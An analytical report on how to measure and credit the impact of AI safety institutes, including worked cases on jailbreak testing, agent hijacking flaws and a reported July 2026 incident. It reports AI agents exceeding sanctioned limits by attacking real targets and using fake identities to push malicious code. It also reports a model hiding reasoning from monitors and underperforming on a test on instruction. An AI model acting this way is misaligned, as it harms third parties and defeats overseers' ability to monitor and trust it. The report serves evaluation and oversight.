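Chockler and Halpern's measure seems to capture how people think about responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on explanation, describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people judged how responsible each member of a group was for the group's result in a triangle-counting game. The measure predicted those judgements better than asking whether the result would have changed without the person. This helps when choosing a measure the public will find fair, but it doesn't show that the public's judgements are right.

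Chockler and Halpern also suggest using degrees of responsibility to test how well a system would survive failures. If three groups each have a responsibility of 1/3 for catching a flaw, any two could have failed and the third would still have caught it.

### Fixed percentages

The National Audit Office's rates of 100%, 50% and 25% avoid this arithmetic. If the institute claims 100% of the 14 flaws that only it caught and 50% of the 36 that others also caught, it gets credit for 32 flaws, close to its Shapley value of 30.5. The difference comes from the nine flaws that all three groups caught, of which it should have claimed a third instead of half.

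If the other two groups use the same rates, the three claims add up to 90.5 flaws, slightly more than the 86 they caught. If they all claim 25% of the shared flaws, the total is only 65.75. The 50% rate works well here because most of the shared flaws were caught by exactly two groups. If ten groups had caught the same flaw and each claimed 50%, their claims would add up to five flaws. When several actors are all necessary, the correct rate for each is 100%, and the double counting is as bad as with the 51 deaths.

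### Who counts as an actor

The most serious weakness of Shapley values as a measure of credit is that they depend on which actors are counted. Sempere imagines an Indian state that spends $60 million to vaccinate 30% of its 10 million people, and a charity that raises the rate to 35% by sending reminders. If the government is counted as one actor, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations. If the government is instead counted as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's value drops to about 45,000, even though everyone's actions are the same.

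The institute's credit is just as sensitive. Finding a flaw prevents no harm until someone repairs it, so the developer's engineers have a reasonable claim to be on the list:

| Actors on the list | Institute's Shapley value per 100 flaws |
|---|---|
| Testing team, institute, researchers | 30.5 |
| Testing team, institute, researchers, repair engineers | 12.25 |
| Developer (testers and engineers together), institute, researchers | 8 |

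The value falls because the institute's reports achieve nothing in any order where the institute joins before the people who can repair the model. The institute's marginal credit is 14 in every row. An institute that wanted a large number could leave out the engineers, and a developer that wanted the institute to look unimportant could present itself as a single actor.

In *Shapley Values II*, Sempere (2020) says he would like a group's credit to equal the sum of its members' credits however they organise themselves. He acknowledges that the Shapley value does not guarantee this, and no other rule has all of its properties. He considers an official list of actors as one remedy, but is reluctant to give up treating organisations as single actors when that is convenient.

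For a public agency, an official list seems a reasonable compromise. Someone outside the agency should draw it up before anyone calculates the credits. The agency should also publish the result for at least one other plausible list, because readers ought to know if the institute's share might be anywhere from 8 to 30.5.

The Shapley value also does not account for effort. Sempere gives the example of a man who hears of a good project that needs $1,000 and 100 hours of work, and calls a friend who provides all the money and labor. If the project would not have happened without the call, the caller gets half the credit. An office that forwards researchers' warnings to a developer could get as much credit as the researchers, provided there was no other way to reach the developer.

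### Deciding what to fund

Shapley values can mislead a treasury that uses them to decide whether to keep the institute open. Suppose each flaw would do £1 million of damage if nobody caught it, and the institute costs £20 million for every 100 flaws it looks for. Its Shapley value of £30.5 million is higher than its cost, so it looks worth keeping. But if the other two groups carried on as before, closing it would let through only 14 more of those 100 flaws, so the country would save £20 million and lose £14 million.

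Marginal credit is also the right measure for an expansion. If extra staff raised the institute's chance of catching a flaw from 50% to 60%, it would catch 10 more flaws per 100, but only 2.8 more would be repaired, because the other two groups would have caught the rest anyway. The institute's Shapley value would rise by 6.1, because it would also take 3.3 flaws' worth of credit from those groups. A second institute that caught exactly the same flaws as the first would prevent no additional harm, yet it would have a Shapley value of 18.25.

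Parfit's miners example shows the same danger in simple equal shares. Suppose four people are already going to a platform to save a hundred trapped miners, and a fifth could either join them or save ten other people elsewhere. Joining would give the fifth a one-fifth share of the credit, or 20 lives, which seems better than saving 10. But the four would have saved all the miners anyway, so if the fifth joins them, ten people die who could have been saved.

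Sempere replies that Shapley values handle this case correctly because they account for what the fifth person could do elsewhere. With the figures he suggests, the fifth person's Shapley value is 28 lives for leaving and 26 for staying. This favors the right choice, but it is a roundabout way to find that leaving saves ten more people.

The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Sempere quotes, raises a harder case. Alice and Bob can each give $1,000 to a joint project that needs both payments and produces 15 units of good, or fund separate projects that produce 10 units each. If Bob has already paid for the joint project, Alice's money will produce 15 units there and only 10 elsewhere. But her equal share of the joint project is 7.5 units, so if she simply compared Shapley values, she would choose the worse use of her money. Ord suggests treating people who have already committed as part of the background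 and dividing credit only among those still deciding.

Sempere objects that this rewards whoever commits first. Bob could pay early for his favourite project to attract Alice's money. This is a real danger, but Alice should guard against it by announcing beforehand which projects she will support. Once Bob has paid, pretending that her $1,000 would produce only 7.5 units helps no one.

Marginal credit can also mislead when neither Alice nor Bob has decided what to fund. Each might reason that the joint project will produce 15 units with their money and nothing without it, so both join, even though separate projects would have produced 20 units in total. Sempere uses this case to argue for Shapley values, which would lead both to choose the separate projects. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* goes further and calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct"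 for situations that involve cooperation. That is too strong, because if Alice and Bob can talk to each other, they can simply compare 15 with 20 without dividing the credit. Parfit similarly advises asking whether a group you belong to could do better by acting differently, and persuading the others if you can.

A treasury should consider cuts together before it relies on the institute's marginal credit of 14 flaws. Closing the institute alone would let through 14 more flaws and losing the researchers alone would let through 6, but losing both would let through 26, more than the combined 20.

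An assessment of a closure should also consider how the other actors would react. If the developer responded by improving its testing and raised the share of flaws it caught from 60% to 70%, only 7 more flaws would get through. If it relaxed because nobody was checking, and its share fell to 50%, 21 more would get through. Marginal credit holds everyone else's behaviour fixed, so it is only the starting point for predicting the effects of a closure.

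Finally, a backup is worth more when the main system is unreliable. If there is a one-in-five chance that the developer rushes a release and its team catches nothing, the institute's average marginal credit rises from 14 to 18.2.

### Publishing the credit

Readers will add together the figures from different annual reports. If the team, the institute and the researchers all publish Shapley values, their combined total won't exceed the number of flaws they caught. The institute's report should print its marginal figure of 14 beside its Shapley value of 30.5, so that readers don't mistake 30.5 for the number of flaws that would have got through without the institute.

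A table showing which group found which flaw is more informative than either number, but real records seldom contain one. Once somebody reports a flaw, the others usually stop looking for it, so the record shows only who was first. Crediting the first finder gives the right total, but it favours whoever gets access to the model earliest. The groups could test separately for two weeks and compare their findings, which would show how far they overlap. The delay would be hard to justify for a flaw that criminals were already using, but it would do little harm before a model's release.

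### Blame

None of these measures can settle who deserves blame. In another of Parfit's cases, two people shoot a man, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither person changed whether he died, so the marginal measure gives both of them zero. Parfit calls it absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. He argues that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

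Philosophers still debate this explanation. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) reports that Frank Jackson thinks people who judge acts by their consequences can safely assess each act separately. Ben Eggleston sides with Parfit against Jackson on this point, but thinks the explanation conflicts with Parfit's reasons for rejecting equal shares, because it gives moral importance to merely taking part in something.

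Under Shapley values, each of the two killers would be responsible for half a death. Sempere admits this is counterintuitive, and a court would not halve each killer's sentence because there were two of them.

The 14 flaws that everyone misses raise the same problem for an AI safety institute. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives the team, the institute and the researchers each a responsibility of 1 for every missed flaw, because any one of them could have caught it. Yet the developer chose to release the model, while the researchers may have been volunteers with no duty to test it.

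Chockler and Halpern also define a "degree of blame", which averages an actor's responsibility over the situations it thought possible beforehand. In their example, one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. This measure accounts for what the actors knew, but Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out what the actors intended and what else they could have done. An inquiry into a missed flaw would have to examine both, starting with whose job it was to look for the flaw.

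## What AI safety institutes do and what records it leaves

An AI safety institute, like the dam inspectorate, lowers risk mainly by getting other people to act. Developers decide whether to repair a model or delay it, and ministers decide whether to change their plans. Five main routes lead from an institute's work to less harm:

| Route | Steps | Records to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing flaws | Testers defeat a safeguard and report how; the developer repairs it; attackers who would have used the flaw fail | The report, the developer's log of the change, a retest |
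| Changing releases | Results reach the developer before launch; it delays, restricts or alters the model; misuse falls | Launch plans from before and after the results arrived |
| Spreading tools and standards | The institute publishes software or guidance; other testers adopt it and find more dangers; developers deal with them | Downloads, code built on the tool, contracts that cite the standard |
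| Preparing government | Officials learn of a danger early; they change plans or issue advice; an attack does less damage | Briefings, exercise reports and revised plans, many of them secret |
| Funding research | Researchers take up a neglected problem; they find a safeguard; developers use it | Applications, grant letters, papers, later use by developers |

### Where each route can fail

Repairs leave the best records, because developers log changes to their software and can repeat the attack afterwards. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), written by UK AISI's director, reports that the institute's staff attacked OpenAI's and Anthropic's protections against biological misuse and found dozens of vulnerabilities. The usual doubt about such a claim is whether the developers or outside researchers would soon have found the same flaws. An institute can also increase the danger by publishing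 an attack before developers can defend against it. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique for breaking even the best-defended models, so an evaluator should check when the models' developers first heard of it.

Changes to a release are harder to trace to an institute's work than repairs are, because by the time the institute's results arrive, the developer usually has its own test results and may also be worried about a competitor's launch. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is an example of how little one may learn from the public record.

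Governments, companies and academics use Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software, according to Beaumont. But a team that downloads Inspect might otherwise have used another tool. Organisations can also adopt a standard without following it, even one they wrote. In its guidelines, UK AISI recommends fitting the sandbox (the isolated environment in which an AI system runs) to the design of each test. Yet its *Incident Report* (2026) says that the institute's cyber tests gave AI agents open internet access as standard, and that the institute was too slow to reconsider this as the models improved.

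UK AISI's tests may reduce harm by informing government guidance. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the National Cyber Security Centre works closely with the institute. The centre has issued guidance on preparing for more capable AI attackers, but an evaluator would need to know whether UK AISI's tests prompted it and whether anyone followed it. UK AISI itself says ordinary security precautions remain the most effective response. Organisations had plenty of reasons to take them even before AI, so the guidance may have added urgency but little new advice.

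Research takes the longest to produce benefits. In February 2026, UK AISI announced the first 60 grants from its Alignment Project, which studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. The institute and its partners provided £27 million for the project. Applicants who narrowly missed a grant could serve as a comparison group. If most of them did the same work with other money, the grants added little. If most gave up, the grants probably created research that would not otherwise exist, although that wouldn't show that any developer used it.

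### Sorting the published claims

Most of what UK AISI publishes about its achievements describes outputs:

| Claim | Output or outcome | What an evaluator would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30 advanced models tested | Output | What developers did with the results |
| Dozens of vulnerabilities found with OpenAI and Anthropic | Output | How many the developers repaired, and which they would have missed |
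| 62,000 vulnerabilities found in AI agents | Output | How many were distinct, and how many mattered |
| Crisis exercises and briefings for officials | Output | Which plans changed |
| Testing tools in use around the world | Early outcome | Whether the users test better than they otherwise would |
| Safeguards 40 times harder to defeat | Outcome | How much of the rise was due to UK AISI |

Beaumont does say that the institute "helped fix" critical vulnerabilities, which is an outcome, but he doesn't say how many. The 62,000 figure comes from an exercise with the security company Gray Swan. It can't be compared directly with the dozens of flaws found in the biosecurity work, because some flaws matter much more than others.

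### The 40-fold rise in effort

UK AISI's testers looked for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets round a model's rules for many different forbidden requests, in each of two models released six months apart. Experts needed 40 times as much effort to defeat the newer model's safeguards as the older one's, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

This 40-fold rise in the time needed to break a model is a real improvement, and it is a closer measure of harm than a count of tests. But it compares only two models and is not an average for the industry. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that every system the institute tested could still be bypassed, and that protection varied between companies. A 40-fold rise also doesn't mean 40 times less harm. If the first model had taken ten minutes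 to break, the second would take less than seven hours, which would deter a casual attacker but not a determined group.

The obvious rival explanation is that the developers, who built the safeguards, would have improved them anyway. They can certainly make large gains by their own methods. OpenAI's report on its safety tests, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of jailbreaks meant to extract high-risk biological help. Sol refused 5.8% of them and Astra refused 97.3%, an improvement OpenAI attributes to its own training against automated attackers. The gap exaggerates the progress because OpenAI chose prompts designed to beat earlier models, and the improvement came after the period covered by the 40-fold claim. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that safeguards would not have improved without an institute.

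Suppose the hours an attacker needs rose 40-fold, and the developers would have managed a 20-fold rise on their own. UK AISI would then have doubled the hours, and could claim half of the final number. Measured in doublings, its share would be only about 19%, because a 40-fold rise is about 5.3 doublings and the institute would have supplied one of them. Both calculations are correct, so an institute that publishes a percentage should say which it used.

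A developer could measure the effect of the repairs it made after UK AISI's reports by switching off only those repairs in the second model and asking fresh testers to break it. If testers needed seven hours with the repairs and three without, the repairs added four hours. The developer would have to run the test in private, since it recreates old flaws, and would still have to estimate which of those flaws its own staff would have found. Until a developer runs this test, UK AISI can reasonably claim to have contributed to safeguards at the companies it worked with, but it has no basis for claiming a particular share of the 40-fold rise.

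### GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI tested Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026. One test simulated difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 trials when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. For instance, it invented identities to get malicious code into other people's software. Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in the real world.

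The institute also looked at how easily people could monitor the model. Astra could solve much harder maths problems than Sol without writing out its reasoning. When it did write out its reasoning, it followed instructions about how to do so 93% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol. Both abilities could help a model hide what it is doing. In long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing, which could undermine monitoring that relies on them.

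OpenAI has not credited any change in the release to these findings. The system card's sections on UK AISI's work describe results and limitations but no repairs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, says the company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections. It says OpenAI did so because its own tests showed that Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws without human guidance, and because agents in one of its earlier cyber tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, mentions UK AISI or CAISI.

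OpenAI's silence about any effect from UK AISI's tests is only moderate evidence that they changed nothing. If a developer that had changed a release because of UK AISI would say so half the time, silence halves the odds that the tests changed this one. The stated reasons are also OpenAI's own account, and a company may prefer to present its caution as its own idea. An evaluator would ask OpenAI for its launch plan from the day before the institute's results arrived and compare it with what the company released. On the public evidence, UK AISI should record the Astra test as an output with no known effect on the release.

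The test may still prove useful. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that, in its simulations, Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. This would have been new information to customers who had read only OpenAI's summary, which calls Astra better aligned than Sol. UK AISI also reported that an explicit rule against using the internet cut the attacks from 12% of trials to 0.4%. If companies that run such agents began adding the rule and cited the test, UK AISI would have evidence of an outcome.

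### CAISI's record

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST, the American standards agency to which it belongs. This count is another measure of output, so anyone trying to assess what the evaluations changed would need a list of them, with the date each developer received the results and what it did next.

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI had just signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and had renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements let the government test models before release. The news came a day after reports that the Trump administration was considering making developers get government clearance before releasing new models. A developer that expects such a rule has a reason to be careful whatever CAISI's testers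 find, so if it delays a model, the cause could be the test, the threat of regulation, or both.

In July, CAISI and UK AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models at cyberattacks. The finding is useful to officials deciding how quickly to prepare. Because the assessment was joint, anyone adding up the two institutes' totals should count it only once.

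### The incident of July 2026

Testing can also create risk. In late July 2026, UK AISI was running a cybersecurity exercise in which AI agents had to break into a simulated network. The institute had given the agents real internet access and, with the developers' cooperation, switched off filters that normally block harmful cyber activity. Some of the agents went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations.

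| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | The exercise begins, and the unsanctioned activity falls between this date and 28 July |
| 28 July | Security staff notice unusual traffic; within about an hour, UK AISI stops the runs and isolates the machines |
| 3 August | UK AISI tells OpenAI |
| 3 September | OpenAI publishes results from UK AISI's new test of Astra, which used only simulated networks |
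| 1 October | UK AISI describes security changes to its tests and the work that remains |
| 23 October | UK AISI publishes an analysis of why one of the models behaved as it did |

UK AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but a human reviewer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on somebody being alert.

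The incident was contained an hour after the security alert, but the activity may have gone on for up to three days before the alert because UK AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. UK AISI had also misconfigured the task in some runs, so the agents wrongly believed they could not solve it within the rules. It had some warning, having reported on 21 July that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

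The institute halted all related evaluations and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. Its incident report gives no date for restarting the halted work, but some testing had resumed by early September at the latest, since OpenAI had the Astra results by then. UK AISI could not complete its tests of how easily people could monitor Astra when it worked as an agent. OpenAI's system card mentions limited testing time but doesn't link this to the pause. Any tests of new models lost to the pause belong in the accounts, as does the staff time spent on the incident. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* puts the number of past transcripts the institute had searched for similar behaviour at about 40,000.

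The incident should count against the agency according to its expected harm. If an agency claims credit for lowering a risk in a year when no disaster would have happened anyway, it must also accept a debit for raising a risk in a year when no disaster happened. No damage is known, so the actual harm was small or zero, but the expected harm was larger because a less careful reviewer might have approved the code.

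UK AISI points out that open internet access and disabled filters were common practice. Other testers had similar problems. OpenAI (2026) describes an incident at Irregular, a private testing company, whose misconfigured system let models reach the public internet and exploit a real website. Anthropic found four incidents of its own, all in tests built by one partner. Common practice explains the mistake, but it reduces UK AISI's debit only if someone else would have run the same dangerous exercise in its place.

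The institute also says that this is "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". The claim has some merit, because the incident led directly to the simulated test of Astra, and OpenAI promised to review how outsiders test its models, although Irregular's incident gave it a second reason to do so. But UK AISI was not looking for this behaviour, and the Astra test later produced similar evidence without touching a real network. A fair assessment would credit the institute for what it learned and did afterwards, but also count the risk it took to learn it. Someone outside the institute should make that assessment. UK AISI has said it intends to have METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, review the incident independently.

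### False reassurance

An institute can also do harm by making people feel safer than they are. A model that completes a dangerous task shows that it can do that task, which *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls a lower bound on the model's abilities. A model that fails may only have lacked better tools, more time or a cleverer prompt. UK AISI has found that letting agents use more computing power raises the abilities it measures.

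A model might also fail a test on purpose. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning flagged fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong. Nobody has shown that Astra does this without being told to, but OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably tell if Astra did.

The harm from wrongly passing a dangerous model depends on how people respond to the pass. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous capability, tests catch 80% of those, and developers make the ones they catch safe. Two models in a hundred will then pass despite being dangerous. If everyone stays as careful as before, testing removes 80% of the expected harm. If developers drop other safeguards after a pass, and each missed model does five times as much harm as a result, testing doesn't reduce expected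 harm at all. If tests catch only 30% of dangerous models, an increase of about 43% in the harm from each missed model is enough to cancel the benefit.

An evaluator can check whether this is happening by looking for decisions that cite a clean result, such as a developer loosening a restriction or a minister postponing a law. UK AISI gave little basis for such decisions with Astra, because it told readers that it had tested only a narrow range of bad behaviour and was making no claim about how well people could monitor the model overall. Such warnings help only if the summaries that ministers and customers read include them.

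### Risk that moves to open-weight models

Fixing a flaw in a closed model, which people can use only through its developer, may lead attackers to switch to an open-weight model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so its developer can't monitor users or withdraw it, and users can often remove its safeguards. UK AISI reported in October 2026 that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models worked well, but that further training might undo the protection.

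In July, the institute had estimated that two of these models, the recent GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

An institute's credit for a repair should therefore exclude attacks that succeed on another model instead. Suppose a repaired safeguard stops 100 attacks a year that would have succeeded, and 60 of the attackers switch to an open-weight model, where half of them succeed. The repair has prevented 70 attacks. As open-weight models catch up with the repaired one, more attackers will switch and more will succeed, so a repair that looks permanent in the developer's log may prevent far fewer attacks after six months.

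Work on closed models is still useful, because running a large open-weight model takes money and some skill, and the newest closed models will still be ahead. A delay of a few months also helps if defenders use it to fix their systems, so an evaluator would have to check whether they did. The 4-to-7-month estimate covers only cyber skills, and the gap could be quite different for help with biological weapons.

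### What an official evaluation would require

None of the institutes' published counts is an impact evaluation. In Britain, the place to look for one is the government's Evaluation Registry. UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which promises in its evaluation strategy to register all of its evaluations there (DSIT, 2025).

The strategy also commits the department to following the Green Book and Magenta Book, so an evaluation of UK AISI would have to follow their rules on baselines and causes. DSIT expects to spend roughly 1 to 10% of a programme's budget on evaluating it, depending on the programme and the existing evidence. For the £27 million Alignment Project, that would be £270,000 to £2.7 million, which should be enough to study what happened to the rejected applicants. Programmes with budgets above £40 million that need approval from the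 department's Investment Committee must also have a steering group to provide outside challenge.

DSIT acknowledges that such work is difficult because samples are often small, benefits can take years or decades to appear, and the links between a programme and its results are indirect. All three problems apply to UK AISI. A steering group could make the work easier by deciding which records to keep before the next test begins. The developer would deposit its launch plan with the evaluator, the institute would log each finding when it reported it, and the evaluator would see both before anyone knew whether the release had changed.

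## A worked case: flaws found in ChatGPT Agent and its safeguards

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, browses websites and carries out tasks for its users, sometimes while logged in to their accounts. Both institutes tested it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (September 2025) links specific fixes to the institutes' findings. The company's documents on GPT-6 Astra do not make such links.

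CAISI found two new flaws in the released version of ChatGPT Agent. A skilled attacker who used them together could have taken control of a user's session and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration of the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI worked on the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping people make biological weapons. Between May and August, it sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in these safeguards.

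Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which chose the examples and looks responsible when it praises government testers. It admitted that its own staff had missed serious flaws, but the admission is not very damaging because, in OpenAI's account, a flaw lasted only one day.

### The claims and their baselines

CAISI could claim: "From the day of our report until the end of 2025, we lowered the chance that criminals would hijack ChatGPT Agent sessions through these two flaws, because OpenAI fixed them sooner than it otherwise would have." The baseline is OpenAI with the same security staff, hired testers and rewards for outsiders who report bugs, but without CAISI's test of the released product.

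The claim needs an end date because OpenAI changes its products often. It might have fixed the flaw by accident when it rebuilt part of the agent, and CAISI's credit would have ended then.

UK AISI's baseline is harder to establish, because its testers met OpenAI's staff about once a week while OpenAI was still building the safeguards. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again, so UK AISI's testing influenced every finished version. The best available baseline is that OpenAI would have launched both products on the same dates, with safeguards shaped only by its other testing.

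OpenAI says it "triaged" (sorted by urgency) more than a dozen reports, and that some of them led to repairs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), dated 17 July, gives a more definite account, in which UK AISI found seven universal jailbreaks over four rounds of testing and OpenAI patched all seven. These are probably among the dozen or so reports, so adding the two figures would probably count them twice. UK AISI began testing on an older model with older safeguards, and the seven attacks later worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. UK AISI's claim to credit therefore concerns the product OpenAI would have launched, not one that people were already using.

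### From a report to less harm

Both theories of change have the same five steps, but the evidence for them differs:

| Step | CAISI's two flaws | UK AISI's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Testers find a weakness that attackers could use | Shown on the released product | Shown on prototypes, with access that attackers lack |
| The developer learns of it from them | CAISI reported it immediately | Frequent meetings with technical staff |
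| The developer repairs it | Within one business day | Seven attacks patched by launch, and other changes afterwards |
| The repair holds | No published retest | UK AISI found the safeguards much harder to beat by the end |
| An attacker who would have succeeded fails | No known attacker | No known attacker |

Neither institute knows of anyone who was about to attack. It is also doubtful that an attacker would have found the flaws UK AISI found, because its testers had help from OpenAI that an attacker would lack. OpenAI gave them models with some guardrails removed, unpublished details of the safeguards, and the private reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

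In ordinary use, OpenAI reviews and bans accounts that keep asking dangerous questions, and it expects that anyone trying to make a biological weapon with ChatGPT Agent's help would have to do so for weeks or months. By the end of the collaboration, anyone developing a universal jailbreak would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned them before they finished. Some of the weaknesses UK AISI found may have been out of reach for any real attacker, and repairing those would have prevented little harm.

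CAISI's staff at first thought the two flaws were useless because other protections in the product blocked them. Further work showed that an attacker could get past those protections. This supports CAISI's case for credit, because another tester might have found one of the flaws and dropped it before doing that work.

### Would someone else have found CAISI's flaws?

OpenAI had plenty of other testers. Before the launch, its own staff and several cybersecurity organisations looked for ways to hijack ChatGPT Agent. CyberScoop noted that the company already worked with selected outsiders who searched its products for flaws. None of these testers seems to have caught the two flaws before the public release, but they might have found them in August or October.

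Research on ordinary software gives a starting point. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used 2,679 records of mostly serious flaws in four products to measure how often two separate parties reported the same flaw. The rate was 12.7% overall, with 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for the Android phone system and 3.5% for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The OpenSSL rate rests on only two duplicates among 57 flaws, and OpenSSL's records miss some duplicates. For example, they list only one finder for the Heartbleed flaw, although two teams found it within days of each other.

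Quick repairs hide rediscovery because researchers have little reason to report a flaw once it is patched. Nearly all the duplicates in such data therefore arrive before the repair. After CAISI reported its flaws, others had about one business day to report them too. If five other people had been a week away from finding them, OpenAI's records would probably contain no duplicate reports. The lack of a known duplicate is thus almost no evidence that only CAISI could have found the flaws.

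More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. That is some reason to think that anyone else who was going to find the flaws CAISI found would have done so fairly soon.

Ablon and Bogart, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, reached a lower figure from a private group's collection of flaws unknown to the software makers. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports that outsiders independently found 5.7% of the flaws within a year and under 1% within 90 days, and that 40% became public at some point in the period the data cover. The collection is small and may be unusual, since a group that wants to keep using its flaws has reason to choose ones that others will miss. Herr and Ablon later presented their findings together in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* and warned that the length of time examined can change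 the rate considerably.

These rates are for single flaws. If CAISI's attack needed both flaws, repairing either would have stopped it. At the older research's rate of 12.7% per flaw, and assuming independence, the chance that somebody else would have found at least one is 1 − 0.873², or about 24%. That leaves a chance of roughly 76% that nobody else would have found either. At Ablon and Bogart's yearly rate, the chance that nobody else would have found a given flaw within a year is 94%.

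### What changes when AI finds the flaws

Those figures come from a time when people did most of the searching. Willison (2026), writing in April, quoted Willy Tarreau, a software developer, who said that reports to the Linux operating system's security mailing list had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day. Tarreau said that most of the reports were correct, and that different people were now reporting the same bug every day, which had never happened before. Linux's documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, says that bugs found with AI often reach several researchers on the same day. Torvalds, who leads the project, regards such bugs as "pretty much by definition not secret", according to TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*.

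One contributor to oss-security's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a mailing-list discussion, had a different experience, sending about a dozen reports to a major project without hearing that any was a duplicate. This is weak evidence against Torvalds's claim, because even at the old rate of 12.7%, a dozen reports would contain no duplicates about one time in five.

Two experiments measured rediscovery directly. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten cheap models could find 95 flaws that an AI system had already found in public software. The best model found 65, or 68%, in four attempts, and all ten together found 85. But the models were told which files to examine, which removes much of the work. The researchers work for AISLE, the company whose system had found the flaws, and the set included only flaws that AI could find.

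David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, got a much poorer result with six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos model, although they too told the models where to look. The best of three models found two of the flaws, another found one and the third found none. The type of software may explain part of the difference. The six flaws were in low-level systems software, which is mostly written in the programming language C, and Simecek and colleagues found that their typical model caught only 31% of flaws in C, compared with 81% in JavaScript.

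The right baseline for CAISI is what testers could do in July 2025, not in 2026. David and Gervais's two weaker models have identifiers from May and July 2025, so their poor scores may be a better guide to what CAISI's rivals could do than the best model's score. But CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws, and every other tester had the same tool, though outsiders can't scan OpenAI's private code as they can scan Linux. The newer evidence mostly limits how long CAISI's credit should last, because if the flaws had survived into 2026, OpenAI's own staff would have had much better tools for finding them.

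Outside researchers working without a government agreement have found other serious flaws in OpenAI's agents. On 18 June 2025, the security firm Radware reported one in Deep Research, a tool whose abilities OpenAI built into ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI fixed it by early August, and Radware saw no sign that anyone had exploited it, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*. Another firm, Zenity, reported a flaw in ChatGPT's Workspace Agents on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it four days later (SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw*).

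These were different flaws, so they are not rediscoveries, but they show that capable people were searching the same kind of product. Radware's case also shows that another finder might not have led to as quick a fix. OpenAI fixed the flaw about six weeks after Radware reported it, perhaps because the repair was harder or because the report came through the ordinary bug-reporting channel. If CAISI's direct contact with OpenAI saved six weeks, that is part of what CAISI contributed.

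### Would someone else have found UK AISI's weaknesses?

OpenAI's other tests of its biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours over three campaigns. In one campaign, 16 people with relevant doctorates submitted 179 conversations for review, and 16 of those conversations exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds. In each case, OpenAI either patched the weakness or decided that its rules allowed the content. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours testing and found three partial weaknesses. CAISI also had early access to the biological safeguards. After the launch, OpenAI offered rewards for universal jailbreaks.

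The 5,000 hours that other testers spent make it more likely that somebody would have found the weaknesses UK AISI found without its help. But if those testers missed them, the weaknesses were hard to find and UK AISI deserves more credit. OpenAI has not published how much the two groups' findings overlap, so readers can't tell whether the other testers missed them.

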